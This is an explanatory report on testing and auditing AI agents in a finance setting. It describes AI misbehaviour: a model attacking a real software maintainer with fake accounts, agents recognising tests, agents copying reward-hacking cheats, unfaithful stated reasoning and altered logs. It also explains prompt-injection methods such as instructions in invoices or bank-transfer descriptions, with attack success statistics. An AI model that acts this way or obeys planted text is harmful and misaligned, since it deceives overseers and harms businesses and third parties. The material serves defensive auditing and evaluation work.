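A test is a poor guide to how an agent will behave in deployment if the agent recognises the test and acts differently as a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute investigated a related problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had no connection with the test, but the model's reasoning described real people as simulated.

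*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the incident, covers eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models' reasoning also mentioned far more often that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

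Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It might have held back if it had believed the systems were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while reasoning that the person was simulated.

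Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises. Suspecting a test probably wouldn't help a reconciliation agent read a garbled payment note much better, but it could make the agent follow a rule more carefully. Results on conflicting instructions are therefore more doubtful than those on ordinary matching. An agent can also easily spot a stress test if 20 strange payments arrive in a row from "Test Customer 4".

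The best reply to this objection is to test on real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues real, anonymised conversations from their openings. Models then suspect a test about as often as they do in live use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this idea to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast misbehaviour before releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The data exclude enterprise customers and companies that connect through an API, so they provide little evidence about finance agents. Work that relies heavily on tools is also especially hard to simulate, because the test has to imitate the outside systems too.

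The distributor has an easier task because it owns the real data. It can scatter the 20 conflicting notes, with realistic customer names, among thousands of genuine bank lines. The trial alongside the accountants is even better because every deposit in it is real. If the agent gets 0.1% of matches wrong in the test but 0.8% in the trial, the test was a poor predictor, either because the agent recognised it as a test or because the cases were too easy.

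### Agents that copy one another

Agents that each pass their own tests may still misbehave together. The best evidence concerns reward hacking, which means passing a test by exploiting flaws in its grading. Single agents already do this, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents to study how it spreads.

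Each agent received a programming problem with an error in its answer key, so that every correct solution failed one test. Agents were instructed not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

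| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

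The high cheating rate in the first round came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Small differences between test and live instructions can therefore undermine a test. For example, telling the reconciliation agent that "matches that balance to the cent are accepted" might encourage it to invent a bank fee.

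There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a finance department. All the tasks were programming problems that nobody could pass honestly, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The results still undermine the assumption that an agent's record alone predicts its behaviour in a group, though they do not show that the distributor's agents would cheat. An honest alternative to cheating, like the distributor's exception queue, is not enough protection either, since Vaid's agents also had one.

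If the distributor adds credit and approval agents, it should test all three together, using the live instructions and a shared ledger. Testers could plant a few wrong matches in the ledger, marked as posted, then compare the results with a run on a clean ledger. The agents would pass if the planted matches led to no additional errors of the same kind.

The test should also include matches that staff have reversed. In Vaid's experiments, a note saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat. The distributor could hide reversed and rejected matches from its agents' searches, but Vaid did not test whether removing bad examples stops the cheat from spreading.

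## Adversarial prompt testing

In adversarial prompt testing, testers write inputs meant to make the agent break its rules or misreport, as a dishonest customer or employee might. Stress testing covers difficult inputs that arise by accident, such as bank files that arrive late. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it again, whereas late files don't become more common because the agent handles them badly.

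Adversarial prompt testing looks for text meant to give the agent orders, such as a sentence in a customer's payment note. The agent may obey such text even if every server is patched, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. This testing overlaps with two kinds of test that companies already run. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the software around the agent, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. Ordinary fraud tests look for false facts, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived, which can mislead both people and agents.

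### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a supplier sends the distributor an invoice for $12,000, and an agent in accounts payable reads it. The file also contains a passage addressed to the agent, claiming that the invoice is already approved. A person would find the passage odd, or might not see it at all, but the agent may take it as an instruction and schedule the payment.

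This is an indirect injection, because the attacker reaches the agent only through a document. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent, as when an employee tells it to ignore its posting threshold.

Both work because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from data. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a demonstration of the same weakness using a bank record. In the test, an attacker sent a customer of the digital bank Bunq €0.02, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the field and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security company that has Bunq as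 a client. The distributor's agent also reads descriptions in its bank feed, and anyone who knows the account number can write one.

Criminals are already trying to manipulate AI agents through text in emails and websites. Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that on 22 October 2026 the firm Sublime Security saw fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, with hidden text for any agent that read the email. Another firm, Barracuda, found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. These cases don't show how often agents follow such instructions.

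### Attackers, entry points and breaches

COSO's Principle 8 asks organisations to assess fraud risk. Emett includes manipulating models through crafted prompts under this principle, and warns that agents with more power than their task needs can make the risk worse. A company should ask how people inside and outside could exploit the agent, and whether its existing fraud controls would stop them. An auditor can therefore ask for an adversarial test under the existing principle.

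The test plan should begin with who might attack and what they would gain. For the reconciliation agent, it might look like this:

| Attacker | Possible gain | Where the text enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer | Closes invoices for less than the amount owed | Payment notes, transfer descriptions |
| An employee who steals customer payments | Has later payments credited to the wrong accounts, which hides the theft | Text fields in the ledger, instructions typed to the agent |
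| An outsider | Obtains information about customers, or causes disruption | The description on a tiny transfer |

The auditor can go through every field the agent reads and check who can write to it. Farao, in *What Auditors Need to Know About Agentic AI*, adds the agent's memory to the usual list of emails, documents and web pages, because stored text can affect the agent's work long after it arrives. The ledger poses a similar problem, because a customer's note looks like the company's own data once someone copies it there.

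The plan also has to define a breach before anyone sees a result. For an agent that can pay suppliers, an unauthorised payment is the obvious breach. The reconciliation agent cannot pay anyone, but it could close an invoice without a matching payment. It could also disclose one customer's data to another or make a false report, for instance by telling the accountants that a customer had agreed a discount.

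The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid that action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time but met both conditions only 8.5% of the time. Nobody reads the agent's explanation of an automatic posting, so the distributor should count every wrong posting, whether or not the agent hides it.

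### Testers, access and records

The distributor could test the agent using its own staff, outside specialists or an automated attacker, a program that writes an attack, checks the agent's response and tries again. The auditor should record the testers' skill, time and budget, and what they could see. An outsider knows little about the agent, but an employee may know its instructions word for word. A customer also gets some feedback, because the next account statement shows whether the invoice closed.

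Known attacks are an easy place to start. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while those that had succeeded only against less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to know anything about the distributor's agent.

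Adversarial prompt tests, like stress tests, should run on a copy of the ledger, with the same instructions and safeguards as the live agent. For each attempt, testers should record the input, the model version, the active safeguards and everything the agent did. They should restrict access to these records because they contain working attacks.

Emett lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the deficiencies that a company should evaluate for severity and cause. A remediation log then records the problem, its cause, the correction and the results of follow-up tests. One failed replay of an attack is not enough to show that the correction worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack did not always work again on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single replay will fail half the time even if the correction did nothing, but five replays in a row will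 all fail only about 3% of the time.

Testers should also vary the attack, since a correction may block only the original wording. They should then run ordinary payment notes through the agent to check that the correction has not caused it to send hundreds of legitimate ones to the queue.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that is about 63%. At €0.02 a transfer, 100 attempts through the bank feed would cost €2 plus any fees.

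An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts they can make before somebody notices. If staff would investigate after the fifth strange note, the same 1% success rate per note gives the attacker only about a 5% chance overall. An alert on suspicious notes is therefore valuable even if it misses the first few.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. We can check this assumption against published results for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on tests the company ran or commissioned before release.

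| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The formula's estimate is close for a few attempts but much too high for many, probably because the models were weak in some scenarios and strong in others, and more attempts add few breaches where a model is strong. An auditor should therefore report how many scenarios had at least one breach as well as the overall rate.

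The formula's result can also be too low if an attacker learns from each failure. The research institute AI4I (2026) tested jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its developer's rules) rather than injections hidden in documents. Fixed disguises worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites.

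If the distributor wants at most a 5% chance that any of 100 attempts will succeed, *p* must be no higher than about 0.05% under the formula. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a breach. Only an automated attacker could make that many at a reasonable cost, and the result would still apply only to attacks like the ones it tried.

### What the public tests found

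*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest public competition, held that year. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. When the aim was a prohibited action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This gap matters for finance agents because they read outsiders' documents all day. The 62,000 successes are only about 3.4% of all attempts, so the averages must use a different base. Success rates are hard to compare across studies because their bases can differ.

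In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a competition that tested only indirect prompt injections. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design the scenarios, and the institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also took part. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

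Each attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page, could read the conversation that led up to it, and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made the models easier to fool. However, agents that call business tools, as the reconciliation agent does, were the easiest to attack, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

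Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the 2026 competition, built a benchmark from attacks that worked on many models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% for agents using business tools. Anthropic has an interest in these figures, but Gray Swan ran the test, and the report excludes models that the competitions had targeted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers.

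### Why a clean result proves little

In July 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against the model was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic's report then covered 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and the test set-up had changed slightly.

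Test results can depend heavily on how good the attacker is. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 91% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. When Anthropic added a filter that inspects material before the model acts on it, the rate fell to 18%, but every scenario was still breached at least once.

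Both versions had trained on the test scenarios, an advantage no real attacker would have, and Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive. The 91% is therefore a poor forecast of attacks on a finance department, but it does show that the 2.7% depended heavily on the attacker.

Published defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of the defences bypassed in that study had previously been reported as having no successful attacks against them. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

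If an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of postings, that supports an upper limit on the error rate because the other postings resemble the sample. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks, because attackers choose whatever works and have not written most of those attacks yet. If 5,840 attempts fail, the auditor knows that these testers failed with the methods, access and time they had. This is stronger evidence if the testers were skilled and could adapt, but it does not put an upper limit on the risk.

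A test result can also be attributed to the wrong model. Gray Swan's new attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success was against Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. An auditor should ask the distributor's vendor whether it uses a similar fallback, and the test record should show which model answered each request.

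### Limits on what the agent may do

If no test can rule out a successful attack, the distributor can plan to limit the damage from one. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. The reconciliation agent has no payment tool, so nothing in a customer's note can make it send money.

The agent could still close a $48,000 invoice against a $20 deposit and record the difference as a discount. Suppose ordinary code rejects any automatic posting that writes off more than $50, and stops all automatic write-offs once they reach $2,000 in a month. Even an attack that works every time would gain a customer at most $50 per deposit. All such attacks together could cost the distributor at most $24,000 a year, well below the $200,000 materiality threshold. For this kind of loss, the auditor's conclusion no longer depends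 on the agent resisting every attack.

The auditor can test these limits the same way as any fixed program, because the code applies them whatever the note contains. A limit written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because an attacker can try to override it with more text. Farao advises auditors to check that boundaries are technically enforced, not just documented, and to ask for a complete list of approved tools with evidence that the company blocks all others.

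Limits create extra work because they also catch legitimate write-offs. If 3% of the 9,200 automatic postings include a legitimate write-off of more than $50, the new rule adds 276 items a month to the queue, an increase of about a third.

They also cannot take away the powers the agent needs for its job. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read. An employee hiding a theft might get the reconciliation agent to credit one customer's payment to another. The amounts would balance and nothing would be written off, so the $50 limit would not prevent this. A separate check that the paying bank account belongs to the credited customer would catch it.

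Some attacks work by deceiving people who trust the agent. The attack on Bunq's assistant put a phishing message in its answer to the customer, so the assistant did not have to move any money. Similarly, a payment note could lead the reconciliation agent to put a false explanation in the queue, and an accountant who believed it might approve the $48,000 write-off that the agent could not post itself.

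## Tracing data and actions through an agent

If an accountant approves a $48,000 write-off because of a false explanation in the queue, someone will later have to work out what the agent read, what it proposed and what the accountant approved. Whether they can depends on which records the distributor kept and which system wrote them.

### Five terms that people confuse

Lineage, provenance, log, audit trail and explanation each answer a different audit question. A company can have any one of them without the others.

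| Term | Meaning | Audit question | How it can exist alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | The origin of a piece of data | Where did this come from? | A payment note carries the name and date of the bank's file, but nothing shows what the agent did with it |
| Lineage | The recorded path from source data, through each transformation and action, to a result | How did the source become this figure? | The path leads from a spreadsheet to a ledger entry, but nobody knows who made the spreadsheet |
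| Log | A dated list of events that a system writes as it runs | What happened, and when? | The agent's log lists 60,000 searches and postings, with nothing to link them to particular deposits |
| Audit trail | Records that let someone follow one transaction from start to finish, including who approved it | Who did this, and with whose approval? | It shows who approved a match, but not which documents the agent had read |
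| Explanation | An account of why the agent chose a result | Why this match and not another? | The queue contains a fluent paragraph with no records behind it |

An auditor can often check a match without an explanation of how the agent made it, because the match is right or wrong either way. Explanations matter more for estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, because no document contains the right answer.

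### What to record about an agent

COSO's 2026 guidance uses the manufacturing term "bill of materials" for the list of parts that make up an AI process. The list includes prompts, outputs, system messages (the company's standing instructions to the model), the model version, its parameters and any plugins. Elsewhere the guidance adds inputs, source references and confidence scores. An agent also needs a record of its tool calls and the approvals it worked under.

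Suppose a customer's deposit of $7,215 arrives on 12 March. The agent matches it to invoices for $4,900 and $2,330, less a $15 bank fee, and posts the match by itself. The distributor would keep the following:

| Item | Record for this posting |
| --- | --- |
| System message | Version 12 of the agent's instructions |
| Prompt | The request to match bank line 4417 |
| Model version and parameters | The vendor's exact version name, temperature and other settings |
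| Retrieved sources | The payment note and both invoices, as the agent received them |
| Tool calls | Each ledger search with its terms and results; the posting command with customer, invoices and amounts |
| Output | The proposed match, the $15 fee and a score of 0.97 |
| Approval | The version of the posting policy that allowed the agent to post without a person |

Logs often record an action but leave out its details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the data it returned. The paper also proves that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. If the distributor's log has no field for the confidence score, nobody can check the 0.95 threshold for any of the 9,200 postings.

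The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues point out that agents' logs rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate steps. If the agent scores a match at 0.93, then tries again and gets 0.96, a log of only the final attempt looks the same as the log of an ordinary posting.

Standards for what such logs should contain are not yet settled. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) surveys the drafts as of September 2026. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A record could meet that minimum by giving the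 action as "posted match", without the customer or amount.

### Backwards from an entry, forwards from a document

To trace the $7,215 posting backwards, the auditor starts with the ledger entry and works towards the documents:

1. The accounting system's own log shows that the agent's account made the entry, and an identifier leads to the agent's record of the match.
2. That record contains the bank line, the note, the two invoices, the score and the policy version. The auditor checks that this version allowed the posting.
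3. The auditor finds the deposit on a statement obtained from the bank, and compares the amount, date and payer.
4. Delivery records show that the customer received the goods on both invoices, and the customer's original email confirms the wording of the note.

This supports the entry. But the auditor could repeat the test for all 9,200 postings without finding a deposit the agent had dropped, because each test starts from an existing entry.

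In the forward test, the auditor takes each of the 10,000 lines on the bank's statement and looks for it in the ledger or the queue. The auditor has to match line by line and let each bank line support only one posting, because comparing totals can miss errors. If the agent dropped three deposits and posted three others twice, there would still be 9,200 postings and 800 queued items. The test also has to start from the bank's statement, not the agent's copy of the bank feed. If a faulty file reader lost three lines before they reached the agent, an auditor who started from the agent's copy would find nothing missing.

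The auditing standards call these two properties occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. A posting without a real payment closes an invoice that the customer still owes, while a dropped deposit leaves an invoice open after the customer has paid it. An ordinary program can run the forward test on every line each night. Parts of the backward test need a person to read notes and emails, so the auditor would normally do that test on a sample.

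### What makes a claim about an agent auditable

Companies make broad claims about their agents, such as that a person approves every important action. Zhao adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner checks a statement against agreed criteria. A claim is auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide the claim and who writes them, and the decision rule. The records must also be obtainable.

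The claim "The agent posts only matches it is sure of" fails this test. The distributor could instead claim that every automatic posting in March met version 4 of its posting policy, which requires a score above 0.95, an amount of at most $50,000 and a write-off of at most $50. The records would be the agent's log, the accounting system's log and the history of changes to the settings. Under Zhao's rule, one proven violation contradicts the claim. The records support the claim only if they capture every posting and every posting complies. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable.

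Zhao adds three conditions for agents. One is **coverage**, which means having evidence that every action was recorded. The agent's own log is not enough, but the accounting system's log can provide this evidence because every posting has to pass through that system.

**Authorisation** has to be tied to the exact action. In Zhao's worked case, an agent emails a document to a journalist's address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The server that issues permissions has no approval naming that recipient and that attachment, so the email breaks the firm's policy despite the click. The distributor could have the same problem if its queue records only "item 2291 approved" for the $6,130 deposit, because the agent could then post a different match from the one the accountant saw. A system other than the agent should write the approval, and it should name the customer, both invoices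 and the $20 fee. Even then, the approval would not show that the accountant understood the match.

The last condition is **completeness as well as integrity**. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit to one entry breaks the chain. However, a hash chain does not reveal events that were never logged.

Zhao proves the point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, every posting in March complied with the policy. In the second, the agent made one additional posting that broke the policy and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict, and a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. A better reader or a stronger signature on the log cannot fix this.

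The all-or-nothing rule is stricter than the standard in an audit of ICFR, where a control can be effective despite an occasional failure. Zhao leaves out materiality and sampling, so a contradicted claim is not automatically a control deficiency. The distributor could write a tolerance into the claim, such as the controller's limit of 0.2% wrong postings.

### When the records cannot decide

Suppose a storage fault destroys an hour of approval records on 18 March, and the ledger shows that 12 matches from the queue were posted in that hour. The auditor cannot tell whether the accountants approved them. Treating the gap as compliance would reward companies for losing records, while treating it as a violation would mean reporting 12 policy breaches on the evidence of a storage fault alone. Zhao recommends reporting that the claim that the matches were approved is undecidable, naming the missing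 record, and reporting the loss as a separate finding about record-keeping.

The auditor can re-perform the 12 matches from the bank statement and the invoices. If they are all correct, the accounts are correct too, but the auditor still has no evidence that the approval control worked during that hour.

Records can also be inconclusive when none are missing. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. A person may have used the same account, so nobody can tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

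Zhao acknowledges several limits. The worked case is invented, and nobody has tested the method on a real agent. Zhao did not have access to two of the logging standards, and the other drafts may change. The chapter leaves out privacy, responsibility across chains of agents, and rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The proofs also assume that the company may omit actions from its records but never invents them. Invented entries are a familiar kind of accounting fraud, so the auditor still needs the backward test.

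### Intact logs that are wrong

A hash chain can verify a log that misreports what the model wrote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) experimented on the harness, the software that runs a coding agent and usually also writes its log. They made one harness leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 logs.

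Logs also lose events even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Logs from 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model were missing tool calls in this way. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader.

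Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records. The AI reader that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Yet the AI readers could name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. A log can therefore be useful for understanding an agent's work and still be weak evidence that the work happened as described.

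It helped to have a second record, written outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness, the model and the computer. In 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. An AI attacker that knew the rules found one way to avoid detection, by reusing a genuine sentence. All 35 such attempts went undetected until the researchers let each recorded sentence count only once, just as each line of a bank statement should support only one posting.

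None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The distributor's bank and accounting system already keep independent records of deposits and postings, but nothing independent records the agent's searches. If the agent found another pair of invoices that fitted the deposit and left that search out of its log, the ledger would not show that the search had happened. The distributor could route the searches through a gateway that keeps its own log.

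### Chains across several vendors

The problem grows when a transaction passes through agents on different vendors' platforms. In Acciarri and Sullivan's example of the technology company, each platform recorded only its own part of a sale. They recommend central logging and a shared identifier that follows the transaction through every system. As a simple test, they suggest picking a transaction at random and asking the company to reconstruct it from start to finish.

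The approval agent's log would show a documented reason for the distributor's $180 credit. The auditor would need a shared identifier to trace that reason back to the reconciliation agent's guess about damaged goods.

Recovering a broken chain afterwards is difficult. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, the method was only 21.5% to 24.5% accurate, although the alternatives reached 4.2% at most. The company also has to install the method in advance, and it helps little with entries that are mostly numbers.

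### A model that nobody can run again

Auditors like to re-perform controls, but running an agent again in December cannot prove what it did in March. The vendor of a hosted model may have withdrawn the version the agent used in March, and even if that version is still available, the same request can produce a different answer.

The auditor can re-perform the match without rerunning the model. They can use the bank statement and the invoices to check whether $7,215 was the right amount for those two invoices less a fee. They can also rerun the fixed code that compared the score with the threshold, using the recorded 0.97. They can't check the score itself, because nobody can make the old model produce it again.

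The vendor may be able to confirm what the model wrote. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside record byte for byte. They checked only one provider, so the distributor should find out what its own vendor stores, for how long, and whether an auditor can obtain it.

On this evidence, an auditor can reconstruct the distributor's postings from records that the agent does not control. The searches behind those postings are harder to reconstruct, and chains of agents without a shared identifier may be impossible to trace.

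### Whether an agent's stated reasoning is evidence

The FRC suggests that audit firms build tools that provide an explanation with each output, so that auditors don't misinterpret it. The explanation may include references to the information the model considered and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Using the chain of thought this way is reasonable, but doing so doesn't make it a reliable account of what produced the output.

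Researchers test this by giving a model a misleading hint and checking whether it acknowledges using the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on exam questions with hints such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. The model mentioned the hint in both its reasoning and its visible answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in its reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The paper also describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which two models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

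Young's percentages are approximate because the study searched for keywords. A word such as "consistent" can appear in a model's reasoning for other reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase. Still, the models differed widely, and the share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. An accountant who sees only the short explanation in the queue may miss something in the agent's fuller reasoning.

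The experiment closest to finance comes from researchers at the bank BNY. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 invented clients and name the three client details that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to see whether the choice changed. In 57.6% of responses, a detail the model had not named mattered more than at least one of the three it had named. When the models rated the risk of prompts instead, the figure was 25.8%, so the reliability of explanations depends on the task.

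An auditor can run this kind of test on a copy of the reconciliation agent. If the agent attributes a match to the customer's note, the auditor removes the note and runs the agent again. A different match would support the agent's explanation, while the same match would cast doubt on it but not disprove it, because the agent may be able to find the same two invoices from the amount alone.

Other tests remove steps from the reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models, but 74% to 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. The general-purpose models' answers mostly didn't depend on the written reasoning, while o4-mini needed most of its steps.

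Using more AI to check the reasoning has had mixed results. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covers cases where models took illogical shortcuts without disclosing them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own reasoning in a separate session, it recognised all 13 verified cases but also raised 40 false alarms. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity. An AI predictor with access to these tools was no better than one with only the transcript at forecasting which changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour.

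An auditor should therefore treat an agent's reasoning as a set of claims to check. "The customer's note names invoices 1041 and 1043" is useful because the auditor can read the note, while "The match is clearly correct" gives the auditor nothing to check. Reasoning can also reveal a problem, for instance if it mentions an instruction in a payment note to grant a discount. But the agent may have followed such an instruction even if its reasoning doesn't mention one.

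### The cost of keeping records, and privacy

Computing costs are a weak reason for keeping poor logs. If the agent's full record takes up 100 kilobytes per bank line, a month's records come to about 1 GB. The outside record that Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the logs it was used to check, and they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. Nian and colleagues report that checking and signing each tool call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At six calls per bank line, that would add about eight minutes to the agent's work each month. Staff time costs more, because somebody has to secure the records, review them and find the right ones when an auditor asks. Emett describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork" and wants documentation in proportion to a process's significance.

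Privacy is a harder constraint because payment notes contain names, account numbers and occasionally private details, such as an illness that explains a late payment. A complete record copies this information into prompts, search results, outputs and the agent's reasoning. Zhao advises limiting the independent record to the fields the decision rule needs, and restricting who can access it and how long it is kept.

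The distributor could keep amounts, invoice numbers, scores, versions and approvals for as long as the accounts require, and store the text of the notes separately with an earlier deletion date. If the hash chain contains only a fingerprint of each note, it will still verify after the text is deleted. The fingerprint also lets an auditor confirm that a copy supplied by the customer is the note the agent read. It cannot restore the text, so if the customer has lost the email too, it may be impossible to settle a dispute about its contents.

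The deletion date should therefore fall after the auditor's tests and after the period in which customers usually dispute a match. Deletion also has to cover the model vendor's copies, which an auditor might need to confirm what the model wrote.

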